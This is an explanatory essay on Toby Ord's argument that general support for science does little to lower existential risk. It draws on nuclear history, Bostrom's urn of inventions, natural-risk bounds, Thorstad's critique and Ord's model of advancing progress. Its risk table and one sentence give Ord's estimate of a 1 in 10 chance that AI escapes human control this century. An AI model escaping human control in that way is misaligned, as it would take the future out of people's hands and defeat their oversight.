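# Toby Ord's argument that general support for science may not reduce extinction risk

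## What Ord said and what the claim means

Toby Ord is a philosopher at Oxford University who studies the risk that humanity will destroy itself or otherwise lose its future. In 2017 he argued, very briefly, that general support for science may do little to lower this risk. Science leads to new technology, which is the source of much of the danger, so more science overall may not make humanity much safer. The argument is part of a debate about longtermism, the view that people matter equally whenever they live, and about what longtermists should work on or fund.

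Ord made the argument on 6 September 2017 in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether any approaches to protecting the future were obviously too broad. Ord named improving science. He said that just pushing on science was unlikely to be particularly helpful "because this begets technology, which begets some of the risk". He called this a guess, and said that thinking on the subject was at an early stage and that strong arguments in either direction would be very helpful.

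Ord came to these questions from global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. When he spoke to Wiblin, he was writing *The Precipice* (2020), which discusses the same worry about technology at length.

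### Kinds of risk

Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but that potential could also be lost while a few people, or even a few billion, survive. In an interview with Fitch about the book for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord gave two examples: a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers permanently, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never loses power. A dark age from which humanity recovers does not count, however terrible. Extinction risk is one part of existential risk, and Ord's remark about science applies to the whole, since new technology could cause extinction, permanent collapse or permanent totalitarian rule.

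Natural risks come from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity, such as nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which limits how high natural risk can be. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that total natural risk cannot be much higher than about one in 10,000 per century.

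Ord estimates the total existential risk over this century at one in six, nearly all of it anthropogenic. This is a best guess, open to revision, and unlike the estimate of natural risk, it isn't based on a record of 2,000 centuries. But the argument about science doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk is one in 600, which is still more than ten times the natural risk. If most of the danger came from asteroids and volcanoes, more science would look like straightforward protection, and there would be little reason to accept Ord's remark.

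### Broad and targeted interventions

Wiblin's question about approaches that are "too broad" used a distinction that Ord had introduced earlier in the conversation and credited to the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) places ways of influencing the distant future on a spectrum from broad to targeted. Improving education for talented young people is at the broad end, because it relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Trying to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth is at the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere between. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) described the choice as between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with whatever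 challenges arrive.

Beckstead's thesis, from which Ord took the distinction, lists improving science among the promising broad approaches. Ord's argument doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two were after different things. Beckstead was looking for trajectory changes, meaning lasting changes to the course of the future. These can be small and unconnected with catastrophe, such as a slightly better political system that persists for a very long time. Ord was talking about existential risk, and science could easily do well on Beckstead's measure and poorly on Ord's. Beckstead is also cautious about what invention achieves, because many discoveries mainly make things happen sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later.

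Ord favoured some broad kinds of work, so breadth alone was not his complaint about science. Just before the exchange about science, he had recommended work on what he calls risk factors, conditions that would not end humanity by themselves but make other dangers worse. His main example was war between great powers. He guessed that such a war would lower humanity's chance of getting through the century by a percentage point or more, but warned that his numbers were made up. Working for peace and international cooperation is broad, and so is making civilisation more patient and prudent, which Ord also favoured. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an intervention may be broad in the sense that it affects the future along many causal paths. General scientific progress has at least as many paths as promoting peace, but some of them lead to weapons, while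 most of the paths from promoting peace plausibly lead towards safety.

Ord also thought that targeted work could aim at some other mechanism that matters for humanity's survival, rather than at the dangerous technology itself. His example was stockpiling food. Someone living two or three hundred years ago could not have known about the risk from asteroids, let alone nuclear weapons, but might have guessed, correctly, that stored food would help in many disasters.

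The same thought experiment supplies the best-known argument on the other side. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom EA Forum quotes, imagines a man in England in 1500 who wants to prevent the end of the world and spends his life on worthless research into the Devil and the Apocalypse. Had he added a little to science or economic growth instead, he would have helped humanity develop vaccines, rockets and the wealth to pay for protection against real threats. Ord largely accepted this in the interview, saying that continuing the Enlightenment was plausibly among the best things anyone could have done at the time. In *The Precipice*, he replies that circumstances have changed. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, and people can work on those directly. His claim is therefore about the period since human activity overtook nature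 as the main source of danger. The historical case may prove less than it seems to even about the past, because the growth of knowledge that led to vaccines and rockets also led to the atomic bomb.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Science produces technology.
2. Technology produces much of the existential risk that humanity faces.
3. A general push on science brings forward dangerous and protective technologies together.
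4. So a general push on science is unlikely to reduce existential risk by much.

This version goes slightly further than what Ord said in the interview. He spoke of technology begetting "some" of the risk, and the stronger "much" is based on his later estimates. He also didn't state a premise the argument needs, that danger and protection arrive together. Without it, an opponent could agree that science creates dangers but reply that whoever funds science gets the protection first.

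Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow with certainty, because the dangers and protections that arrive together may differ in size. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten years of extra research would add 0.3 percentage points of existential risk through new dangers and remove 0.4 through new protection. The net reduction would be 0.1 points, and a small error in either figure could turn it into an increase. If the research instead removed 2 points and added 0.3, general support for science would be an excellent way to protect humanity and Ord would be wrong. His guess amounts to a judgement that the first case is closer to reality. The only evidence for it in the interview is the observation that technology is behind some of the danger.

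Ord's claim can also be read more modestly. He said that pushing on science was unlikely "to particularly help", so it might still help a little, but less than other work. On this reading, the argument is about where the next pound or the next year of someone's career should go. According to the EA Forum, *The Precipice* gives a separate reason to favour targeted interventions, which is that broad ones already receive tens of thousands of times more funding, so extra effort probably achieves more on targeted ones. That would hold even if science did reduce risk on balance. But it would hold equally for education, so only Ord's point about technology is specific to science.

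On both readings, Ord is talking about additional support for science. The four steps have no bearing on whether humanity would be safer if it had never taken up science.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

Ord claimed in 2017 that more science does little to lower existential risk. Someone can accept this and still support science warmly, for the sake of medicine or because knowledge is worth having.

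Ord made a different claim in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a paper from June 2024. He imagines all progress arriving a year early and finds that nobody knows whether this would be good or bad, because the answer depends on whether humanity's end would arrive early too. His 2017 remark was about risk alone, but this claim is that the effect on the whole value of the future, including how well people live, could be positive or negative. The thought experiment also moves moral and institutional progress forward along with science. Real support for science moves science ahead while the rest of civilisation stays roughly where it was, and by Ord's own account of the danger, this should worry people more. In *The Precipice*, he traces the danger to humanity's power growing much faster than its wisdom, and a push on science alone adds mostly to the power.

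Ord does not claim that science is harmful. "I'm no opponent of technology," he told Wiblin, and he credited it with bringing ever more people out of poverty. Human lifespan roughly doubled during the period of rapid technological change, even after counting the ill health that technology caused. Apart from existential risk, Ord said, technology has very clearly been a good thing. In *The Precipice* he goes further and treats technology as indispensable, because without it the accumulated risk of natural disasters would eventually finish humanity off. The problem, he writes there, is "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom". He told Wiblin and colleagues that the lesson was not that people should be Luddites, and in the 2024 paper he calls himself an advocate for progress.

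Ord comes close to the harsher view once. He reasons that if advancing all progress turned out to be bad while advancing some parts of it was good, then advancing the remaining parts would be worse still, and there might even be a case for delaying scientific and technological progress. He does not assert that the initial condition is true.

Two centuries of longer and richer lives are weaker evidence in favour of science than they seem. The gains in lifespan already take account of every harm that has happened, but they could never include a catastrophe that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. Ord made a similar point to Fitch, that there have not been enough generations of technological progress for anyone to know what the once-a-century events look like. People would expect a good record so far whether technology were safe or carried a serious risk of a disaster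 that had not yet happened. The record does not show that the risk is large, either, so Ord's case for that has to rest on what particular technologies could do.

### What the argument turns on

Whether Ord's guess is right depends first on whether research creates more danger than it removes, which the interview doesn't measure. It also depends on how humanity's future ends, because speeding up all progress might bring the end forward or might leave its date unchanged. The present danger may also be temporary. If humanity has to pass through a period of dangerous technologies before it reaches safer ones, going faster could shorten its exposure, and general support for science might lower the total risk even though it brings the dangers sooner.

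The remaining question is whether anybody can tell in practice, early enough to act on it, which research will mostly protect people and which will mostly endanger them. If funders can, they have a better option than supporting science in general. Otherwise, general support may be the only option, and whether it makes humanity safer depends on whether research overall protects people more than it endangers them.

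## How science creates extinction risk and how it removes it

New knowledge becomes dangerous in steps. Somebody makes a discovery, and engineers turn it into a working technology. The technology then gets cheaper and more people can obtain it, until somebody uses it to do harm or has an accident with it. The best-documented case is nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Its development began with one man's idea in 1933 and led to the destruction of two cities in 1945, while the technology was still expensive.

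### From the chain reaction to the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled to England from Nazi persecution, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hit an atomic nucleus and made it release two neutrons, those two could hit two more nuclei, and the reaction would keep doubling until it had released an enormous amount of energy. Szilard didn't yet know of an element that would behave this way, but he feared the consequences from the start, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He patented the idea, which was the only control a scientist then had over the use of his work, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists regarded secrecy as alien to science.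 They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

The element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons could split its nucleus, and Hahn published the result almost immediately, despite his worries about the Nazi government. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022). Within about a week of fission becoming public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of it independently. Hahn was doing basic research and had no weapon in mind. Anyone who funded such work in the hope of general progress would have unknowingly helped bring the bomb closer.

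Szilard now tried to persuade everyone else to keep quiet. A chain reaction would die out if each splitting uranium nucleus released too few neutrons, and nobody yet knew how many it released. When Szilard raised the subject with Fermi in New York, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled, in reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

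In March 1939 groups in New York and Paris each found that fission released neutrons. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, Szilard had little doubt that the world "was headed for grief". The Paris group published its finding. The New York group sent off its papers the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Under pressure from Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller, it then asked the journal to hold them. By early April, Weart writes, Szilard and his friends had won over leading British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

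Joliot-Curie's group refused to join the pact. Its members believed in open science and doubted that everyone would comply, since as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting it. They also feared losing credit for their discoveries, and therefore funding for research on nuclear power. A muddled American news item had convinced them that the main result was already public. On 22 April they published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Both countries then started official research programmes.

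Secrecy worked better a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but agreed when the group's administrative head asked too. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly later that year, gave up on it, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a much rarer substitute. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to withhold a paper that contained the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner hadn't realised this.

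By that summer the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before publishing them. The official US government history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. So physicists did slow their rivals down, as biologists have sometimes tried to do since. But they did so only after a war had made them willing, and by then fission and the number of neutrons it releases were public knowledge.

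A working bomb was still a long way off when the American government first funded the work, in February 1940, with $6,000 for materials. According to Ord, the United States spent $1.8 billion in the last three years of the programme, compared with $15 million in the three years before that, and at its peak the work employed one in every thousand Americans. About 60% of the budget went on separating the rare form of uranium that one type of bomb required. All five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war, but only the United States finished one. The date of the weapon depended much more on one government's decision to spend than on when basic research made the idea available.

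The cost of separating uranium isotopes later fell. During the war, engineers in several countries had tried to separate them with centrifuges and given up. Afterwards, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, using existing engineering, and the method was about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. The huge industrial effort that kept the bomb out of most countries' reach in 1945 was therefore partly a result of engineers' hurried choices.

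The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. After that, the danger came from crises and mistakes. John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even. Ord told Wiblin that during the crisis a Soviet submarine commander tried to launch a nuclear torpedo, but was overruled by a more senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard. It is uncertain whether even an all-out nuclear war would cause extinction, and Ord thinks recent climate research makes it unlikely, unless the models are wrong. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord (2020) puts the chance that humanity would have ended its story in the twentieth century at about 1%.

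Biotechnology has become cheap much faster than nuclear weapons did. Reading the first human genome took an immense international project. In *How can we save the world?* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Ord said that a laboratory could now do it in less than an hour for under $1,000. He also mentioned two techniques for altering genes that students were using in science competitions only two years after the world's leading experts had developed them. The more people can use a technique, the more likely it is that one of them wants to do harm. Harm can also come from accidents. Wiblin and colleagues list several, including the escape of the SARS virus from an institute in Beijing in 2004. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease leaked from a British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe, and it leaked again two weeks after the laboratory regained its licence.

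### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls and no black one so far, but it can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom's example is nuclear weapons, which would have been far more dangerous if they had been easy to make. In 1933 nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would require a vast industrial plant or a few household materials, and it was lucky that the laws of physics made one so hard to build.

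Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like the present one, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Motives also vary so much in such a world that some people would cause destruction if they had the means. He sorts the possible black balls into four types:

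- Type 1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a set of do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.
- Type 2a: powerful states have both the means and a reason to cause devastation, for instance because whoever strikes first with a new weapon gains a decisive advantage.
- Type 2b: a very large number of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to a disaster. A much more severe version of global warming would fit.
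- Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident when somebody first tries it.

Scientists have worried about the last type before. Wiblin and colleagues report that before the first nuclear test, scientists on the American bomb project feared the heat might set off a reaction that would burn away the oceans. They judged this unlikely and went ahead, and as far as anyone knows they never told the President.

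Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his paper, devastation includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global output lasting over a decade. Someone could accept the whole hypothesis and still think extinction very unlikely. Bostrom also doesn't claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. The urn comparison leaves out how the danger of one invention depends on the others. For example, a new virus is less of a threat to people who can make a vaccine quickly.

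Under the hypothesis, better policing and global governance could make an otherwise fatal technology survivable. The astronomer Carl Sagan had made a related point in the 1980s, blaming the danger on power outgrowing wisdom, as Ord later did in *The Precipice*.

Ord admitted to Clearer Thinking that nobody has units for comparing wisdom with power, but the wisdom needed grows with the scale of harm a technology can do. Local government can manage a technology that can only do local harm. If it can harm the whole world, countries have to be able to coordinate. If it could end humanity, they must never fail, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. In the 1940s the Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race. He met Roosevelt and Churchill but failed to persuade them to prevent it by sharing the secret of the bomb with the Soviet Union. Physicists had built the weapon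 in a few years, when hardly any political arrangements existed for managing it. General support for science would do little to create such arrangements.

### How research protects people

Research also reveals dangers that people have already created. In 1983, Sagan and his colleagues, who had been building simple climate models of other planets, noticed that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might rise above the clouds, where rain wouldn't wash it out. The smoke could then block sunlight for up to a decade and bring summer frosts that would ruin harvests across the world. This finding gave governments a new reason to avoid nuclear war. Because it came from research that had nothing to do with weapons, it is one of the better arguments for supporting science broadly. But it came 38 years after the first bombs, when the two superpowers had already built tens of thousands of warheads.

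Astronomers have had more success with asteroids. An asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one in a million chance per century. Astronomers have now searched about 99% of the sky for asteroids this large and found none that will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Ord told Clearer Thinking that the remaining chance for the century was about one in 150 million. The search didn't change any asteroid's path, but it showed that nearly all of the danger was absent for now. If astronomers did find one this large on a collision course, they might not be able to do much about it, because according to Wiblin and colleagues no known method could deflect an asteroid big enough to cause extinction. Deflection is useful against smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a country.

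Scientific progress has made disease less dangerous in some ways and more dangerous in others. People now understand how infections spread, and they have vaccines, antibiotics and quarantine. Cheap genetic sequencing could make surveillance much faster. Ord thinks that if doctors in Wuhan had been able to sequence everything in a sample from an early COVID-19 patient, they would have known within a day that it contained an unknown relative of SARS. But an infection can now cross the world in about a day, whereas before 1492 no disease could have reached both Europe and the Americas. Ord can't tell whether natural pandemics have become more or less dangerous overall. Sequencing is also part of the progress that has made biotechnology available to many more people.

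Nobody can prevent a supervolcanic eruption, which Ord considers the largest of the known natural risks. An eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, may happen about once in 80,000 years. Early humans survived Toba, and newer evidence has weakened the theory that it nearly wiped them out. Supervolcanic eruptions, large asteroid impacts and nuclear war can all darken the sky and destroy harvests, so the main threat to survivors would be hunger. The food stores that Ord suggested would help in all three cases. They require very little new science, because people have known for thousands of years how to store grain and mainly need to be rich enough to set aside a large surplus.

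General progress makes people richer, but they won't necessarily spend the money on telescopes, vaccines and grain stores that could reduce extinction risk. Ord told Clearer Thinking that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on reducing existential risk. In 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord gave Wiblin a reason to expect such neglect: the United States has about 5% of the world's people, so if its government cared only about its own citizens, it would count about a twentieth of the benefit of protecting everyone alive and none of the benefit to future generations. Growth alone doesn't correct this. Ord has also suggested that faster growth in prosperity might raise existential risk.

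### How little natural risk there is to remove

The value of these protections depends on how high the natural risk is, and humanity's long survival puts a tight upper limit on that risk. If natural causes have a constant probability *m* of wiping out humanity each year, the probability of surviving *T* years is (1 − *m*)^*T*. For *Homo sapiens*, *T* is about 200,000.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated how high the yearly background risk of extinction could be, given that humans have survived for 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000, or about 0.7% and 0.11% per century.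 They also applied the method to the whole genus *Homo*, which has survived for roughly two million years, and found a probable limit of one in 870,000 per year. That is about one in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's own estimate of one in 10,000.

Humanity's record of survival might prove nothing about its extinction risk, because nobody could ever observe that humanity had died out. Other species provide a check, because people can find the remains of those that did. Ord told Clearer Thinking that a typical species lasts about a million years, which also suggests a risk of around one in 10,000 per century.

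The same method is nearly useless for anthropogenic risk, because the record is so short. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving until now.

For anthropogenic risk, then, Ord has to rely on judgement. In *The Precipice* he gave these estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020:

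| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Artificial intelligence that escapes human control | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 |
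| Other human causes | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He had already given Wiblin the total of one in six in 2017, and he repeated it on Clearer Thinking in 2021.

Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues the two largest identified risks, artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. He put the chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20%, for a combined chance of 10%. He rated engineered pandemics over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because somebody designing a weapon might be trying to kill as many people as possible, whereas a natural disease spreads best if it doesn't kill everyone it infects.

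Natural risk makes up very little of the total in these estimates. If science eliminated the natural risk of one in 10,000, existential risk over the century would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, from a total of about 16.7%. If the same science also raised the total by a relative 0.06%, it would cancel that gain. Even if Ord's total were a hundred times too high, a relative rise of 6% would be enough. The successful search for asteroids reduced risk by much less, about 0.0001 percentage points. Science can still make humanity much safer, but only by reducing the risks that people create, for instance with better defences against an engineered virus.

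### The view from 300 years ago

Ord conceded to Wiblin that broad progress was plausibly one of the best causes to work on 200 or 300 years ago. Yet by his own estimates, the progress that followed raised existential risk from around one in 10,000 per century to about one in 100 in the twentieth century and one in six in the present one. If the only aim in 1720 had been to get humanity through the next three centuries, stagnation would have been safer, because natural risk over 300 years comes to only about three in 10,000.

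Progress looks better over a much longer period. Without advanced technology, and at a risk of one in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years, while the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions. The historical example therefore supports Ord's view that humanity needs technology in the long run, but it doesn't show that more science lowers the risk within the same century, or that it would lower the risk now.

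Ord also mentioned that moral philosophers in the eighteenth century could instead have argued that the survival of humanity was among the most important issues. He thinks this would probably have made the subject much more prominent in ordinary morality today.

### Whether the estimates are too high

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's figures for biological risk have very little support. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) examines everything Ord says in *The Precipice* to support his estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics. He agrees with many of Ord's facts, but objects that they concern ordinary disasters and that Ord never explains how to get from these to human extinction.

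Thorstad first considers laboratory accidents, citing a thousand-page report that the US government commissioned on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The worst outcome it modelled was 80 million deaths, and it didn't discuss existential risk. Ord describes how the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons and stockpiled tons of smallpox and plague. But Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that, as far as outsiders can tell, twenty years of this work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord's main example of a group with the motive to kill everyone is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried unsuccessfully to use anthrax. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that a motive wouldn't be enough, since Ord also needs to show that such a group could soon have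 the means.

He is just as doubtful about the estimate for natural pandemics. If COVID-19 happened 10,000 times, he writes, nobody would expect even one to end in an existential catastrophe. He also gives more weight to defence than Ord does. Public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and he credits an effective vaccine with ending a global pandemic for the first time.

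One reader of the post pointed out in a reply that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. The reader also argued that past failures are weak evidence about Ord's estimate, because it covers the whole period to 2100. A weapons programme in 2085 would have very different tools from a Soviet one in 1985, and nobody can yet have evidence of what it could do. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve over the same period. He expected the risk to rise, but thought Ord's figure was quite high and found the reasoning behind it opaque.

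Ord and Thorstad disagree less about accidents than the criticism suggests. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't think research on making viruses more dangerous accounted for much of the risk, because an escaped virus would still be too similar to natural ones to kill everybody. His estimate therefore depends mostly on deliberate attacks with future technology, for which there is the least evidence. Thorstad is right that Ord doesn't show how he derived his estimate of one in 30. But this omission doesn't show that the risk is very low, and published forecasts of engineered pandemics differ widely.

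This disagreement has only a limited effect on the argument about science. If engineered pandemics posed no risk, Ord's other estimates would still total about 13%, and a relative rise of less than 0.1% in that risk would cancel the benefit of ending natural risk. Suppose instead that all anthropogenic risk is only as large as natural risk, at one in 10,000. Science would then have to double the danger from human activity to cancel the benefit of ending natural risk, so supporting it would look much safer than Ord thinks. But even if science eliminated both kinds of risk, it would lower the total by only about two in 10,000 over the century. Ord would still be right that a general push on science does little to protect humanity, though only because there would be so little danger to remove.

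## What happens to humanity's future if all progress comes sooner

People want progress mainly because it improves their lives, and a comparison of the dangers research creates with those it removes leaves that benefit out. If supporting science made every later generation better off, it might be worthwhile even if it did little for humanity's safety. Ord set out the mathematics for examining this possibility in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), and applied it to the usual case for progress in his 2024 paper.

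The usual case for speeding up progress is that advances in science, technology and values have tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous. If a burst of effort brought all progress forward by a year, people in every later year would live as well as people would otherwise have lived a year later. Even someone who doesn't mind waiting for benefits could want this, because life would be better in most years. Ord objects that humanity won't last for ever, and that the value of the head start depends on what happens at the end.

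### The value of arriving a year early

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at time *t*, written *v*(*t*), is the value of humanity's existence per year. For a classical utilitarian this would be total happiness minus total suffering, but it could also include knowledge, art or equality. The area under the curve from the present (time 0) to the end of humanity's future (time τ) is *V*, the value of the whole future.

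An advancement shifts the curve to the left by a short time, δt. To find out what this is worth, Ord divides the area into three pieces:

- *A* is the area under the curve from now until δt from now.
- *B* is the area from then until τ.
- *C* is the area for a further δt after τ, if humanity had carried on that long.

Without the advancement, the future is worth *A* + *B*. With it, people skip *A* and go straight to *B*. Whether they also get *C* depends on why humanity ends.

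If the end time is exogenous, progress doesn't change when humanity ends. Ord's examples of such endings are the sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption. Humanity completes *B* with δt remaining and lives through *C* in that time, so the future is worth *B* + *C* instead of *A* + *B*, a gain of *C* − *A*. If value changes little over δt, *A* and *C* are nearly rectangles of width δt, with heights *v*(0) and *v*(τ). The gain is therefore about (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) × δt.

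If the end time is endogenous, advancing progress brings it forward too. The simplest case is a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. A civilisation might also use up its resources, or accumulate bureaucracy and decadence until it fails. In these cases, humanity never reaches *C* and loses *A*, which is worth about *v*(0) × δt, so the future is worth only *B*. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears "the same music minus one good song".

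Suppose a year like the present one is worth 1 unit and the last year of humanity's existence would be worth 10. A one-year advancement is then worth +9 units if the end time is exogenous (unaffected by the advancement) and −1 if it is endogenous (also brought forward by a year). These approximations are accurate to within about 5% if value changes by less than 5% a year. Ord thinks advancing progress by a whole year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, and even a very good opportunity would probably gain only days. A smaller advancement makes both results smaller but doesn't change their signs.

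In an online discussion of the paper, one reader showed that the negative result holds even if extinction has no fixed date and is a matter of chance, as long as the chance depends only on how advanced humanity is. The expected value of the future is then what people gain before reaching next year's level of progress plus what they gain afterwards. Jumping to next year's level loses the first part and leaves the second unchanged. This assumes that humanity would almost certainly have survived the skipped year, and the result could reverse if the jump avoided some real danger.

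Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so advancing it never brings an end closer. He finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme in which people each year receive the next year's benefits and no one ever loses out. The timing of the end also matters for existential catastrophes that leave survivors. If a totalitarian regime will one day make life permanently worse than it is now, the value of advancing progress by a year depends on whether the regime also arrives a year earlier.

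### How likely an exogenous end has to be

Nobody knows which kind of end humanity will have, but the two results can be combined. Let *p* be the probability that the end time is exogenous. For each year of advancement, the expected gain is

*p* × (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) − (1 − *p*) × *v*(0) = *p* × *v*(τ) − *v*(0).

An advancement has positive expected value whenever *p*, the chance of an exogenous end, is greater than *v*(0) divided by *v*(τ). If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, that chance must be above 10%. Ord gives this figure in a footnote and calls the approach "a promising strategy for saving the expected value of progress".

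The threshold depends heavily on how good the final years are. If they are a hundred times as good as the present, a 1% chance is enough, but if they are only twice as good, the chance has to be above 50%. If they are no better than the present, an advancement can't have a positive expected value. The very end of the curve matters here, not its peak. A civilisation could have billions of magnificent years and then dwindle as its stars burned out, which would make the extra year a poor one.

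Ord declines to say which kind of end is more likely, and his estimates for this century in *The Precipice* don't settle the question. If the present risk of one in six per century continued indefinitely, humanity would almost certainly destroy itself, because natural causes make up only about 0.1% of the total. But if humanity survived this century and was then permanently safe from its own inventions, the chance of an exogenous end would be about five in six. The 10% threshold lies between these extremes.

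Ord also suggests modelling an end time that is partly exogenous and partly endogenous. Suppose advancing progress by a year brings the end forward by a fraction *k* of a year. People then get only part of *C*, and the gain becomes (1 − *k*) × *v*(τ) − *v*(0). In the example, the advancement is still worthwhile if the end comes forward by less than nine-tenths of a year.

### Permanent speed-ups

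An advancement gives humanity a head start of fixed length, whereas the head start from a speed-up keeps growing because progress is permanently faster. With a speed-up of 1%, humanity would achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Ord models this by squeezing the curve horizontally by a factor γ, which is 1.01 in this example.

The squeezed curve takes up only τ/γ years. If the end time is exogenous, (1 − 1/γ) × τ years are left over, and people spend them at about the final level of value. The gain is (*v*(τ) − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ, where *v̄* is the average value per year over the whole future. If the end time is endogenous, no years are left over. People pass through the same stages but spend less time at each, and the loss is *v̄* × (1 − 1/γ) × τ.

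The table continues the example and adds the assumptions that humanity would last a million years and that the average year would be worth 9 units.

| Change | Exogenous end time | Endogenous end time | Chance of an exogenous end needed for a positive expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement | +9 | −1 | 10% |
| Permanent speed-up of 1% | about +9,900 | about −89,100 | 90% |

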